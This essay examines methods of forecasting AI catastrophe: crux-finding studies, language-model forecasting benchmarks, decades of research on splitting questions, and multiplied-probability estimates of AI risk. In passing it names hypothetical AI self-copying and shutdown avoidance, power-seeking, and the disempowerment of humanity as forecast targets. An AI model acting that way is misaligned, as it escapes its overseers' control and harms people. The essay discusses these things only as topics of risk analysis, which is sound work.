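In April and May 2023 the institute ran a related project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried domain experts read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median expert 31. They looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's conclusion, and most of these had to resolve by 2030.

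For this the institute needed a second score, the value of discrimination, which measures how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. The score is negative if they expect the answer to increase it.

The arguments persuaded almost nobody. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the experts' fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants attributed their changes to other causes. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would change their minds, and the experts would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the participants expected that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only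 about 5% of the gap between their forecasts, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

The institute suggests that no single question is likely to do much better, because if one existed the two sides would already disagree less. Arithmetic partly supports this. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.12% and she thinks an event is 10% likely, she can't raise her estimate above 1.2% if it happens, because a 10% chance of a larger rise would already put her current estimate above 0.12%.

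But the argument fails when the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. Suppose the sceptic gives it a 1% chance and would move to 10% if it happened, while an expert at 20% gives it a 95% chance and would fall to 1% if it didn't. Either outcome would close much of the gap. So the best cruxes should be near-term events that one side expects and the other doesn't. The participants searched for eight weeks without finding one that strong, which suggests that their expectations up to 2030 were fairly similar.

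Experts and sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median expert expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450. Few questions that can be answered by 2030 would help distinguish between these views.

The two projects also show how much forecasts depend on the exact event. In the conditional trees study, the worried experts would have nearly doubled their estimate of extinction risk after a lock-out. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement objected that a warning shot might frighten governments into acting and reduce the danger. The institute replied that only a handful of experts had answered, and that in the adversarial collaboration a different warning shot, with many deaths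 or great damage, would have lowered the worried group's estimate. A branch labelled only "warning shot" would hide that difference.

### Can language models find the questions?

McCaslin and colleagues hoped that language models might do some of the work, but two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that this is harder than it sounds.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question that should be answered within a 30-day window. The benchmark then used D to measure how much the original question's average market price changed between the 24 hours before that answer arrived and the 24 hours after. This records how the market reacted, so there is no need to ask people how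 they would react. Each smaller question shows only the market's reaction to the answer that happened, but averaging over many questions gives a fair estimate of a model's skill.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a random moment in the window and 0.129 for picking the largest price movement with hindsight. Newer models may do better, since scores rose with general ability, but no model could reach the hindsight figure because some large movements came from surprises or noise.

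A question's wording made a large difference to its score. After jewels were stolen from the Louvre, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another model proposed asking whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, but traders had already adjusted, so the second question scored only 0.002 bits. Wording matters in the same way for anyone who turns an expert's hunch into a precise question, as the institute's writers did.

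A model could also look for questions by predicting what it will be unsure about. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast 59 college basketball games nine times each and 15 Metaculus events about 30 times each. They compared finished forecasts in pairs and recorded the factual questions on which the two disagreed and whose answers could have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked a model to name such questions in advance.

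To compare the lists, the researchers took up to 25 questions from each, grouped those that meant the same thing, and counted the groups with questions from both lists. Then they shuffled the questions between the lists and counted again. If the model had predicted where its forecasts would disagree, the real lists would have overlapped at least as much as the shuffled ones. The overlap for basketball was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% after shuffling, and for the Metaculus events it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. For one game, the model had predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier game. Asking for more specific predictions didn't raise the overlap.

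Extracting the questions from a single finished forecast came closer, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1% in basketball and no shortfall on Metaculus. But one forecast still missed many of the questions found by comparing several.

The models that wrote most of these forecasts were small and cheap, so stronger ones may be better at predicting what would change their forecasts. Disagreement between forecasts also differs from value of information. If all nine forecasts assume that a star player is fit, his fitness never shows up as a crux, yet news of an injury could change every one of them. The experiment involved no people, so it can't show that the institute's experts misjudged what would change their minds. But the interviews depend on people predicting this correctly, so the experiment is a reason to want the 2030 follow-up.

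Comparing many forecasts is an easy way to find candidate questions. Nine forecasts of a basketball game typically yielded 28 distinct points of disagreement, and the ninth was still adding new ones. Reber and colleagues counted all of these equally, so anyone building a tree from them would still have to work out which ones could change the forecast.

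## Does splitting a question give better-calibrated forecasts?

Scenario trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks are all based on the idea that people judge several small questions better than one large one. Researchers have tested that idea since the 1970s, mostly on subjects far from AI. Splitting questions has sometimes made answers much more accurate and sometimes made them less accurate.

### Two ways to score a forecast

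The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, (f − o)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, an 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero, and always answering 50% scores −0.69.

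Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 20% likely expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she reports 20%, 0.20 if she reports 0% and 0.25 if she reports 50%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize errors about rare events very differently. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, her mistake worsens her Brier score by 0.00008, too little to notice among ordinary errors. It worsens her logarithmic score by 0.014, over 170 times as much. This logarithmic penalty is the same D that McCaslin and colleagues used to rank questions, in different units.

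Neither score measures calibration alone. Suppose 10 of 100 events will happen. One forecaster gives every event a 10% chance. Another gives 50% to 20 events, 10 of which happen, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.05, because the second can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Splitting a question could improve either calibration or this ability without improving the other.

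### Guessing the size of the tobacco crop

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate quantities with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students gave a single number. The others estimated the parts, including the population, the percentage who smoked cigarettes, how many cigarettes each smoker smoked per day, and how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes.

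The students who estimated parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons. Splitting helped most on the subjects that students knew least about. For the number of American families, the typical answer was within a factor of 1.4 of the truth with either method. For tobacco, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts. The size of the gain is hard to estimate, because the median direct answer on tobacco was wrong by a factor of 103 in one group of students, 18 in another and 9 in a third.

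Very large numbers confuse almost everyone. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) admit that the 1975 paper misprinted the number of postcards sent to a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and that other papers repeated the figure without question. They suspected that splitting a question helps mainly by letting people avoid such numbers, and tested this with 280 people and ten problems. The table shows the typical error as a factor, so 2 means the estimate was twice or half the true value.

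| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
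| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong call the overall gain roughly 20-fold, but that is the median difference between the two columns. Dividing one column by the other gives a median improvement of about four times. For the four small quantities, splitting typically made the error about one and a half times as large.

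Splitting worked worst on the question about Argentine immigration. The answer was in the thousands, but people had to start from the population of the United States, which they typically got wrong by a factor of two. Their estimates of the parts also varied as much as their estimates of the whole, so splitting replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones.

Arithmetic accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose a quantity is the product of four parts, and a typical guess at each is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction. The errors partly cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3 (1.5 to the power √4). That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 20, but worse than one wrong by a factor of 1.3. If all four errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of about 5.

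MacGregor and Armstrong also asked people how likely their answer was to be within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected to succeed 38.9% of the time and did so 10.9% of the time. Those who estimated parts expected to succeed 32.6% of the time and did so 9.0% of the time. The gap between confidence and success shrank from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points because splitting lowered people's confidence more than it lowered their success rate.

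*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found that splitting a question did not significantly improve calibration, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. Participants gave a range of values for each unknown quantity, including one that they thought it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Some judged the quantity directly, and others judged its parts. Splitting did not significantly improve the middle estimates either. Direct estimates tended to be too low, with many true values above the top of people's ranges, while split estimates tended to be too high, with many true values below the bottom. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants had found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so ease of estimation is a poor guide to whether splitting will work.

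### Averaging over a related event

In those experiments people estimated quantities, usually by multiplying. A forecaster can also split a probability into parts that she adds together. Suppose she wants to know whether a country will pass a binding AI law within two years. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the government changes, a 70% chance that a new government would pass the law, and a 20% chance that the present one would. Her forecast is (0.40 × 0.70) + (0.60 × 0.20), or 40%. If the 70% was ten points too high, the forecast is only four points too high.

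*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) compared this method with direct answers in two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions. The calculated probabilities were more accurate on a quadratic score, a type that includes the Brier score. They also changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attribute the gain to smaller random errors and fewer answers that were too close to 0% or 100%.

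Kleinmuntz had helped to work out the theory eight years earlier. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, treat each stated probability as the person's real belief plus random error, and derive the error of the combined figure from the errors of its parts. A simplified case shows how this works. Let w be the chance of the related event, a and b the chances of the outcome with and without it, and s the typical random error in every judgement, including a direct one. If the errors are independent, the typical error of the combined forecast is roughly

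s × √(w² + (1 − w)² + (a − b)²)

Suppose a related event has a 50% chance and each judgement has an error of 10 points. If the outcome is 30% likely with the event and 10% likely without it, the combined error is about 7 points, compared with 10 for a direct guess. If the outcome is 90% likely with the event and 10% likely without it, the combined error is nearly 11 points, slightly worse than a direct guess, because most of any error in the event's probability carries into the forecast.

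This conflicts with how questions are chosen for conditional trees. McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would move a forecast furthest, so questions with a large gap between a and b score well. But a large gap also makes a question a poor choice for reducing random error, unless the forecaster has good evidence about how likely the event is.

### How many branches are enough?

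Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, studied how the number of related events a forecaster considers affects the forecast. The trade-off appears even in a simple invented example where the branches are equally likely and the forecaster knows this, so her only errors are in judging the outcome on each branch. The table gives the typical error of the combined forecast, in percentage points, under three assumptions.

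| Branches | Errors independent | Half of each error's variance shared | Independent, but each judgement gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 10.0 |

If the errors in different branches are independent, adding branches always helps because the errors average out. If the branches share some error, perhaps because the forecaster is too optimistic about politicians in general, the forecast's error cannot fall below 7.1 points, and most of the gain comes from the first few splits. The last column assumes that every added branch makes each judgement two points less accurate, because the situations become more specific and less familiar. Four branches are then best, and with 16 the forecaster does no better than if she had not split the question.

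Multiplying probabilities along a path lacks this advantage because it does not average out errors. If the estimate for each step is typically off by 20% of its value and the errors are independent, the product of four steps is typically off by about 40%. Long products also tend to come out too low, which is a separate problem from random error.

In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events, both singly and in combination. The probabilities calculated from their separate judgements were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Calculation ought to have helped, because people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013,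 *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*).

### Weak forecasters gained and strong ones lost

Much of the uncertainty about AI concerns what governments and companies will choose to do. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested a way of splitting questions about other people's choices. In April 2019, 96 people in Spain made three forecasts about the next 30 days: whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a cannabis drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would play a hard-court tennis tournament.

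Participants first answered the question directly. They then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act (m) and how likely success was (c), and answered the original question again. The researchers combined m and c in four ways. The strictest rule assumes that the person acts whenever c is larger than m, so it gives only 0%, 50% or 100%. The ratio rule gives c ÷ (c + m), and the logistic rule gives eᶜ ÷ (eᶜ + eᵐ). The fourth rule treats m and c as uncertain and calculates the chance that c is larger than m, moving towards 50% for participants who said they knew little about the subject. If a participant thinks May would want a 60% chance of winning to call an election but has only a 30% chance, the strict rule gives an election a probability of 0%, the ratio rule 33% and the logistic rule 43%.

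The strict rule did worse than the direct forecasts, and the other three did better on average. Combining answers helped the worst forecasters and hurt the best, especially under the logistic rule. That rule cannot give a probability below 27% or above 73%, because m and c both lie between 0 and 1. Its Brier score is therefore 0.07 at best and 0.53 at worst, compared with 0 and 1 for a direct forecast. So the gain may have come largely from preventing extreme answers by people who knew little. Moving every direct forecast part of the way towards 50% might have done as well, but Gomez and colleagues did not test that. About half of the combined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%.

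With only three events, a rule could score well just because it happened to push forecasts in the right direction. But about three in ten participants changed their direct forecast after thinking about the parts, and their revised answers, which do not depend on any rule, scored about 0.05 better on average. Thinking about the parts may have helped them more than the arithmetic did.

### Language models that split questions

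An early test on a language model raised the same puzzle. The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024) gave GPT-4, now an old model, 100 questions from Metaculus. One prompt asked only for a probability, while the other asked the model to break the question into conditions that would all have to hold for a "yes" and multiply their probabilities. The direct answers had a logarithmic score of −0.439 and the multiplied ones −0.206. If the logarithms are natural, a forecaster would get those scores by always giving the right answer a probability of 64% and 81% respectively.

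The result surprised niplav, who had thought it 75% likely that direct answers would win. But the test gave splitting an advantage, because the direct prompt forbade any explanation, and models of that time usually did better when they wrote out their reasoning. Niplav concluded that multiplication probably does push probabilities towards zero, and that the extra thinking more than made up for it. The lower probabilities could also explain the better score. If most of the 100 questions resolved as "no", which is common on forecasting sites, lowering every probability would improve the score without any better judgement.

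*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer comparison, with 38 prompts, 100 questions and four models from 2024. The control prompt asked for a probability but did not forbid reasoning. Changes in Brier score are relative to that control, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Instruction to the model | Change in Brier score |
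|---|---|
| Think step by step | −0.011 |
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Split the question by time | −0.008 |
| Split the question into events | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (multiply rough guesses at the parts) | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the last of these changes was statistically significant, and it was for the worse. Forecasts made with the Bayesian prompt were an average of 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control, so they were more extreme but no better informed. Some questions also had little in them to split, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

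Splitting may have even less effect on newer models that are already consistent, like the best two in Potash's puzzles, because the calculation would give nearly the same forecast as a direct answer.

### Splitting the evidence instead of the future

More recent systems have had better results by splitting something else. They start with a base probability, judge each piece of evidence separately, and combine the judgements by a fixed rule. The arithmetic uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it won't happen:

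new odds = base odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

A factor above 1 raises the probability of the event and a factor below 1 lowers it. If the base probability is 30%, the odds are 0.43. Two pieces of news with factors of 1.5 and 0.8 raise the odds to 0.51, or a probability of 34%. Adding a required event to a chain can only lower the final probability, but adding a piece of evidence can move it either way.

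*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, AuditForecast. It looks for a standard formula that suits the question, such as a model of how much a share price usually moves in a month, and uses it to calculate the base probability. It then searches for news that the formula doesn't cover and merges items that have the same underlying cause. The researchers tested it on questions that resolved in April and May 2026, comparing it with the same language models searching the web and weighing the evidence in prose.

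With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket questions, compared with 0.134 for the prose method and 0.149 for the market's prices. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.087, 0.103 and 0.106. With two cheaper models, AuditForecast still beat the prose method on both markets but didn't beat Kalshi's prices.

Splitting a question helped most when there was data on its parts. On Polymarket questions about cryptocurrencies, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.160 to 0.126. On sports it fell only from 0.254 to 0.252, still no better than answering 50%. For questions about whether a price or other value would cross some threshold, the formula alone scored 0.098 and adding the news lowered that only to 0.094, so most of the accuracy came from the calculated starting point. In a smaller test on 37 events, multiplying the factors scored 0.076 and letting the model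 weigh them in prose scored 0.082, too small a difference to mean much with so few events.

Because the system records each factor, the researchers could check its share-price forecasts afterwards. Another language model, given the actual outcomes, rated 73% of the factors as pointing the right way and 66% as about the right size. The system overstated factors far more often than it understated them. It also missed about a quarter of the relevant factors it could have found. For example, news about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in share prices. The system's searches often turned up this news, but only about half of its forecasts for 22 April 2026 took it into account.

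Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested calibration more directly in *LEAP*, which is unrelated to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of the same name. Their system shows a language model one piece of evidence at a time, so that no item can affect how it reads another, and combines the answers with a base rate. The comparison method gives the same model the same evidence all at once, so any difference comes from how the model used the evidence, not from what it found.

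Splitting the evidence improved calibration. The researchers grouped answers by how confident the model was and measured the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right. On the questions they studied most closely, splitting the evidence cut that gap from 18.4 to 8.8 points. Giving the comparison method the same base rate and about the same computing budget cut it only to 14.7. Accuracy, measured by the Brier score, improved for three of the five models tested and was slightly worse for the other two. The benefit also grew as the time between the evidence and the outcome increased from 7 days to 60. The questions included web-research puzzles as well as forecasts, so these figures don't describe forecasting alone.

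Two parts of the system mattered most. Without the base rate, the gap rose to 21.3 points, worse than the comparison method. Without the step that groups evidence from a common source, the gap was 15.8 points, because several news pages quoting one report then counted as independent reasons.

### When a split is worth making

MacGregor and Armstrong used their results to propose a small test for forecasters. The forecaster asks about 20 people to estimate both the whole quantity and its parts, then compares how much their answers vary. If people disagree less about the parts than about the whole, splitting will probably help. If they disagree as much about the parts, as they did over Argentine immigration, a direct estimate is safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that direct estimates were already good when people knew a subject well, so it makes sense to start with the questions people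 find hardest.

Splitting a question helps more reliably when the parts are forecast from data than when they are judged. Tessier and Armstrong (2015) report in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* that, in earlier research, splitting historical series generally cut forecasting errors by 35%. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum divided series such as highway-safety figures according to the forces acting on them. The error fell by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for splitting, and hardly changed for the three that didn't. Someone forecasting AI could use years of records to forecast the growth of computing power separately, then judge the rest as a whole.

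The number of steps should stay small. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which niplav quotes, warns that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are more complex or less familiar than the whole, or when people tire from making so many judgements. It also found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group.

Almost none of the evidence concerns rare or unprecedented events. The experiments used almanac figures, general knowledge, sports, share prices and decisions due within a month. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to be as bad at estimating very small numbers as very large ones, but they did not test any very small numbers. Their example was the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, which they give as one in 100 million.

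Scoring forecasts of rare events takes many questions. If each event has a 1% chance, a study needs about 300 independent questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen, and many more to tell whether split or direct forecasts were closer. If each event has a 0.1% chance, it needs about 3,000 to have the same chance of seeing one. For an easier test, researchers could use causes of death or industrial accidents whose rates are known, ask some people for the rate directly and others for its parts, then compare both with the records. That would show whether splitting helps people with tiny probabilities, but not whether it helps with an event that has no record, such as losing control of an AI.

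## Why do multiplied probabilities often come out too low?

There is no record of catastrophes caused by powerful AI, so people who estimate the danger often list the steps that would lead to one and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Critics say the results are far too low. Their favourite example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

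Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this forecast to give the problem its name. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was writing in early 2016, when Trump had passed four of the six stages. By Silver's numbers, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74%, roughly what a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the party convention would imply. Yudkowsky blamed three habits:

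- People fail to ask how likely each stage would be if all the earlier ones had gone well.
- They forget that an outcome can come about without every stage on the list.
- They avoid numbers near 0% and 100%, so a long enough list makes anything look improbable. Someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

Silver later accepted part of the criticism. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six equally likely stages give 10% to 15% if each is 68% to 73% likely, so by his own revised figures he was only about 20 percentage points too low at each stage. *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the rival forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium,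 was harsher and described the six stages as a wrong path to which Silver's site had committed itself.

A single result cannot show that 2% was wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The 74% is better evidence, but it covers only the last two stages. Replacing Silver's 25% for those stages with 74% would have raised his forecast to 4.6%, so if 10% was right, his probabilities for the first four stages must also have been too low.

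### Timid numbers

Suppose that each of six steps is 95% likely, given the steps before it. The chance that all six happen is 74%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets 38%, although each of her estimates is only ten points too low.

The error grows with the number of steps. In the table, the event always has a true probability of 74%, but she divides it into more and more equally likely steps. Out of caution, she moves her estimate for each step two-ninths of the way from the true probability towards 50%, which turns 95% into 85%.

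| Steps | True chance of each | Her estimate of each | Her product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 61% |
| 3 | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| 6 | 95% | 85% | 38% |
| 12 | 97% | 87% | 19% |
| 24 | 99% | 88% | 5% |

The same caution has the opposite effect when the steps are unlikely. Three steps that are each 10% likely have a 0.1% chance of all happening. Judging each at 20% gives 0.8%, eight times the correct figure. So such caution lowers a product only if most of the steps are more likely than not.

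Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 steps, of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman denied making the errors, but he had already built a second version that left out the steps he thought very likely to succeed and most of the probability he had set aside for "other" failures. That was sensible, because few people can tell whether they feel 99% or 95% sure of a step, yet thirty steps at 99% multiply to 74% and thirty at 95% multiply to 21%.

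Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities to estimate the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043:

- Researchers invent the algorithms: 60%.
- They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do: 40%.
- Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person: 16%.
- Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers: 60%.
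- Industry massively expands the production of chips and power: 46%.
- Regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%) do not derail the process.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get 0.4%, and they concede that this method is "almost fated to produce low odds". Halving the chance of failure at every step, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, would raise the product to 12%. But three of their probabilities are below 50%, including the 16% that lowers the product most, and hedging toward 50% would have made those three too high. Anyone who thinks 0.4% is too low needs a reason to think that particular steps are wrong.

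### What the earlier steps would prove

Failing to condition each step on the earlier ones can cause a larger error than estimating each step too cautiously. Suppose a forecaster thinks conditions are equally likely to be good or bad for a project. In good conditions, each of six steps independently has a 90% chance of success, and in bad conditions each has a 30% chance. The overall chance of any one step is 60%, and multiplying six of those gives 5%. The true chance that all six succeed is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.3⁶, which is 27%.

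The chain rule also gives 27% if she applies it properly. When the first step succeeds, the chance that she is in the favourable world rises from 50% to 75%, which makes the second step 75% likely. Each further success raises the probability of the next step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores earlier successes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
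| She moves half as far as she should | 60% | 68% | 72% | 74% | 75% | 75% | 12% |
| She moves the whole way | 60% | 75% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 90% | 27% |

Yudkowsky suspects that most people are in the middle row at best. Even those who know the rule update less when they imagine Trump winning four stages than when they watch him win them.

Earlier successes can also make later steps less likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that a country close to powerful AI would frighten its rivals, so they give war and heavy regulation higher chances than they would without the earlier steps. Without that adjustment, their product would have come out too high. They also assume that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today.

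Their steps don't specify when the earlier ones happened, although a forecaster would learn this. If researchers completed the first two steps in 2042, the rest would have a year to follow. If they completed them in 2028, the rest would have 15 years, with very capable AI helping. Someone who expects the first two steps to happen early should therefore raise the probabilities of several later ones.

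Outsiders can't easily tell whether a forecaster has updated enough. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity at 2.6%. He multiplied five probabilities: that people build superintelligent agents (90%), that ordinary training fails to make them safe (30%), that better methods fail too (30%), that no near-disaster leads people to shut the AIs down (40%), and that the AIs can then win (80%). He knew about the fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming, at each stage, that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying this doesn't mean he had avoided it.

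The blogger gave the better methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, which is a little suspicious. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be easy, in which case each approach works 95% of the time, or hard, in which case each works 45% of the time. Each approach then has a 70% chance of working if we know nothing else. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is very likely hard, and the chance that the better methods work drops to 49%. This would raise the total from 2.6% to 4.4%. However, he may have started at 85% and already lowered his estimate to 70% for this reason, and we can't tell from the number alone.

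Harms also shows that pessimists can use the same trick. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and someone cautiously gives each year a 99% chance of survival. The chance of surviving all hundred years is then 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of disaster, although nobody has given a reason to expect one. Multiplying cautious estimates makes any outcome that requires many steps look unlikely, whether it is catastrophe or survival.

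Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, applies the point about conditioning to safeguards. In the model he examines, humanity survives if any one of four things holds: technical obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, governments ban the research, powerful AIs turn out to have harmless goals, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. Someone with no idea how likely these are might give each a 50% chance, which makes the chance of destruction 6.25%. But the best way to catch dangerous AIs may be to use other AIs, which works only if those have harmless goals. If half the chance of detection depends on such AIs, the chance of destruction rises to 9.4%. If a third depends on such AIs and another third on a ban, it rises to 10.4%.

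The correction applies only to people who chose 50% without thinking about how the safeguards relate. In the original model, each probability already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed, so someone who put detection at 50% on that assumption doesn't need to correct it.

### When the list of steps is wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route gives the probability of that route. If the outcome can happen in other ways, its probability is higher. Removing an unnecessary step with probability p multiplies the answer by 1/p, so including a step at 80% makes the product at most 1.25 times too low, and including one at 40% makes it at most 2.5 times too low. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the outcome depends on the unlikely steps.

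Leaving out safeguards has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Grossi adds a fifth layer to the survival model for safeguards nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance of working, it halves the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 3.1%. If it contained four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction would be 0.4%. He concludes that there is no sensible way to choose a number for the unknown part, and therefore none for the total. That goes further than the arithmetic requires, because a forecaster can still say how much the total would change under different assumptions. But it is a good reason to distrust a total given to two decimal places.

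A very small product also needs correcting for the chance that the whole argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives the example of a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Even if the reasoning looks solid, there may be a one in a thousand chance that it contains a flaw. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance in that case, its overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same calculation applies to the 0.4% for 2043. A reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that the ten steps misdescribe the problem, and who would put the probability at 20% if they do, should arrive at about 2.4% overall.

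### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the best-known multiplied estimate of AI risk. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked at the time, later paid for a review of the report by superforecasters recruited by the company Good Judgment. The table compares his probabilities with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023. Each probability is for events by 2070 and assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

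| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that would not seek power are much harder to build than versions that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
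| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's future potential | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

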